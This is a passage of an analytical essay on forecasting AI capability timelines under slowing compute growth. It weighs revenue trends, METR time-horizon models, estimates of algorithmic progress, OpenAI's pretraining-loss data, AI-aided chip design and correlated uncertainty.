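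Revenue growth is the best argument against expecting a plateau as early as 2028, because more revenue pays for more compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. But the acceleration came largely from Anthropic, whose revenue was growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger share of the total. No company can grow that fast for long, and the biggest buyers of AI infrastructure are already spending nearly all their operating cash flow.

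The slowdown could also be worse than Nesov expects. Chipmakers fund research from sales, so if chip spending levels off, their research budgets may too, and price-performance would then grow more slowly than 1.4-fold.

In the illustrative example, suppose spending stops growing two years from now while algorithms keep improving threefold a year. The 1,000-fold threshold is then 3.0 years away, and halving hardware efficiency growth delays it by five months. A million-fold threshold is 7.9 years away, and the same error delays it by a year.

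### How a compute slowdown affects time horizons

Those calculations assume that algorithms keep improving when compute growth slows, but developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast METR's time horizon on the assumption that experiments are the only limit on algorithmic progress. The time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do software tasks that an AI agent completes with a given reliability.

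Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1−β) × (experiment compute)^λ

F is a function whose form is not specified at first. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and under the model this is possible only if F is a power law. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

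To check the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in log time horizon within groups, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data. Ten times as much training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Because the comparison holds algorithms fixed, it tests only the first equation and provides no evidence that experiments drive algorithmic progress.

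For the forecast, they used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | Effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years later |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years later |
| The same, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years later |

Distant milestones are delayed most because more of the progress toward them must happen after the slowdown. Including human researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, made little difference. Halving compute growth then lowered horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

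The illustrative example changes greatly if algorithmic growth always stays in the same proportion to compute growth. Halving efficiency growth in the first row then adds 3.6 months instead of two. With flat spending, the threshold is 12 years away instead of 4.8, and halving efficiency growth doubles that to 24. Whether algorithms can advance without more compute therefore matters more to the late tail than any plausible range for chip efficiency.

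Time horizons have since grown faster than the steady trend the forecast relied on. In the original data, they doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised estimates, puts the rate for recent models at about tenfold a year, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds a doubling about every 3.6 months. For the proportional rule to explain this, OpenAI's compute growth would also have had to rise to about tenfold a year, but its fleet has grown about fourfold a year since 2023.

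Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach one working month, about 167 hours, in the second half of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The comparison is loose because METR has changed its tasks, but a faster trend can reach a near milestone before a later compute slowdown could delay it.

METR researchers have continued this work in 2026. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa published an eight-parameter model in February that predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. In July, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper on whether AI could speed up its own development enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. The 2025 model excludes this by assumption, since neither human nor AI labor affects its rate of progress. In *Updates from METR report* (2026),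 Davidson considers self-sustaining acceleration more likely than before and says the key question is whether the feedback can accelerate with compute held fixed.

### Is algorithmic progress still steady?

The threefold rate in the example is close to several published estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, ranging from about 2.8-fold to fourfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold from time horizons, with a 95% interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold. With flat spending, the 1,000-fold threshold is 6.9 years away at the low end of that interval and 1.7 years away at the high end. At the central rate it is 4.3 years away, and halving hardware efficiency growth delays it by only six months.

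Small-scale experiments suggest slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 1e19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Frontier developers train with tens of millions of times more compute and have private methods, so their gains may be larger.

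OpenAI's recent data point to a much faster rate. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, of the company's models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over all tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower values mean better predictions.

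In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a line with one bend to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. The typical probability given to the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the bend and 17% a year after it. The ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

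This is good evidence against a constant rate of improvement in OpenAI's pretraining. It does not mean that algorithms now improve seven times as fast, because loss also depends on compute, and Raschka notes that OpenAI plotted loss against time, not training FLOP. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the sample of code was small and that a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have affected the older scores.

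The LessWrong user gw offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used compute it already had. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the recent slope. That average, from late 2022 to November 2026, is about 0.047 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate.

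Anthropic's figures partly support a wider acceleration. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes the company's loss curve, and Techkoll reports that METR sees a faster decline in 2026 in that curve too, though it is less clear. Broad indices of AI capability show no matching break in trend.

A forecaster should therefore raise the upper end of the range for algorithmic progress without adopting the sevenfold figure. Raising the rate in the example from threefold to ninefold a year, which doubles its log growth, brings the 1,000-fold threshold forward from 2.55 to 1.8 years. At that rate, halving hardware efficiency growth delays the threshold by only one month.

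### Could AI speed up chip design?

AI could make hardware efficiency grow faster by helping engineers design better chips. It could help most with circuits, number formats, and the layout of memory and wires. New manufacturing generations provide only about half of efficiency growth at fixed precision, so design accounts for much of the rest.

A better design adds no compute until engineers have verified it and the chips have been made, packaged and installed. Nvidia's main data center generations from the V100 to the B200 came two to three years apart, and TSMC's manufacturing generations now take about three years. AI may shorten the design stage, but it cannot remove the time needed to build factories, process wafers and test the results. Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho that lead times are increasing and will slow the growth of compute.

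Suppose AI doubles the logarithmic growth rate of hardware efficiency after a two-year lag, raising annual growth from 40% to 96%. This is a generous assumption, since Nvidia's top GPUs averaged only 55.4% a year, including the jump from tensor cores. In the example with everything growing, compute reaches the threshold three weeks sooner. It does so six months sooner if spending is flat, and nine years sooner if only efficiency grows.

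AI can get more computation out of existing chips more quickly, by writing software that keeps them busier, but this gain is limited. Raising utilization from 40% to an unattainable 100% would give a one-time 2.5-fold increase in compute, which would shorten the timeline by about four months in the example where everything grows.

### Correlated inputs

The inputs to a timeline tend to rise and fall together. High revenue pays for more chips, and more chips allow more experiments. Some algorithms also work better at larger scale. Gundlach reports in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the efficiency gains from algorithms introduced between 2012 and 2023 grew as models used more compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that cuts compute costs by 10% at small scale but makes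 a large run four times as efficient. A developer whose compute stops growing would miss some of these gains, although Davidson thinks the effect is small given how companies probably measure progress.

To show how correlation affects the interval, we assume that each of the three log growth rates in the example has a standard deviation of 30% of its central value.

| Correlation between inputs | 90% interval for the 1,000-fold threshold |
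|---|---|
| None | 1.9 to 3.7 years |
| 0.5 between each pair | 1.8 to 4.3 years |
| Complete | 1.7 to 5.0 years |

Correlation between inputs widens the interval because a bad outcome for one input is less often offset by a good outcome for another. Most of the widening is toward later dates, because waiting time is the gap divided by the growth rate, and a fall in growth adds more years than an equal rise removes. Knowing efficiency growth exactly would barely change the first interval.

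A shortage of compute could push developers toward other kinds of training and give them time to find better methods, which would partly offset the slowdown. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would have a similar effect.

The skew also makes the average arrival time misleading. If there is a 90% chance of waiting 2.55 years and a 10% chance of waiting 21 years, the average wait is 4.4 years, which matches neither scenario. A forecast should give the median and the chance of a late arrival separately.

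### When compute is the wrong variable

Compute is a poor basis for a forecast when developers find a new way to use it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica reports a capability score of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for solving problems, so a forecast based only on pretraining compute would have missed it.

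Models can keep improving this way for some time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight models trained to reason step by step, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rose about half as fast as it did at the open frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading private models.

Counting all compute, including that used for reinforcement learning, removes part of the problem, but a new method can still cause a jump in progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth measure allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, the writer argues that OpenAI and Anthropic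 each had one roughly twofold speedup, in 2024 and late 2025 respectively, perhaps both from reinforcement learning.

Such a speedup may not last. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, on LessWrong, attributes the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning catching up with the scale of pretraining. If this catch-up ends soon, it will have moved the longer trend forward by less than a year.

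For a milestone one or two years away, recent measurements of the capability are usually a better starting point than compute, because they already include gains from new training methods. Compute becomes more useful for longer forecasts, or for estimating the effect of a shortage of chips, power or money.
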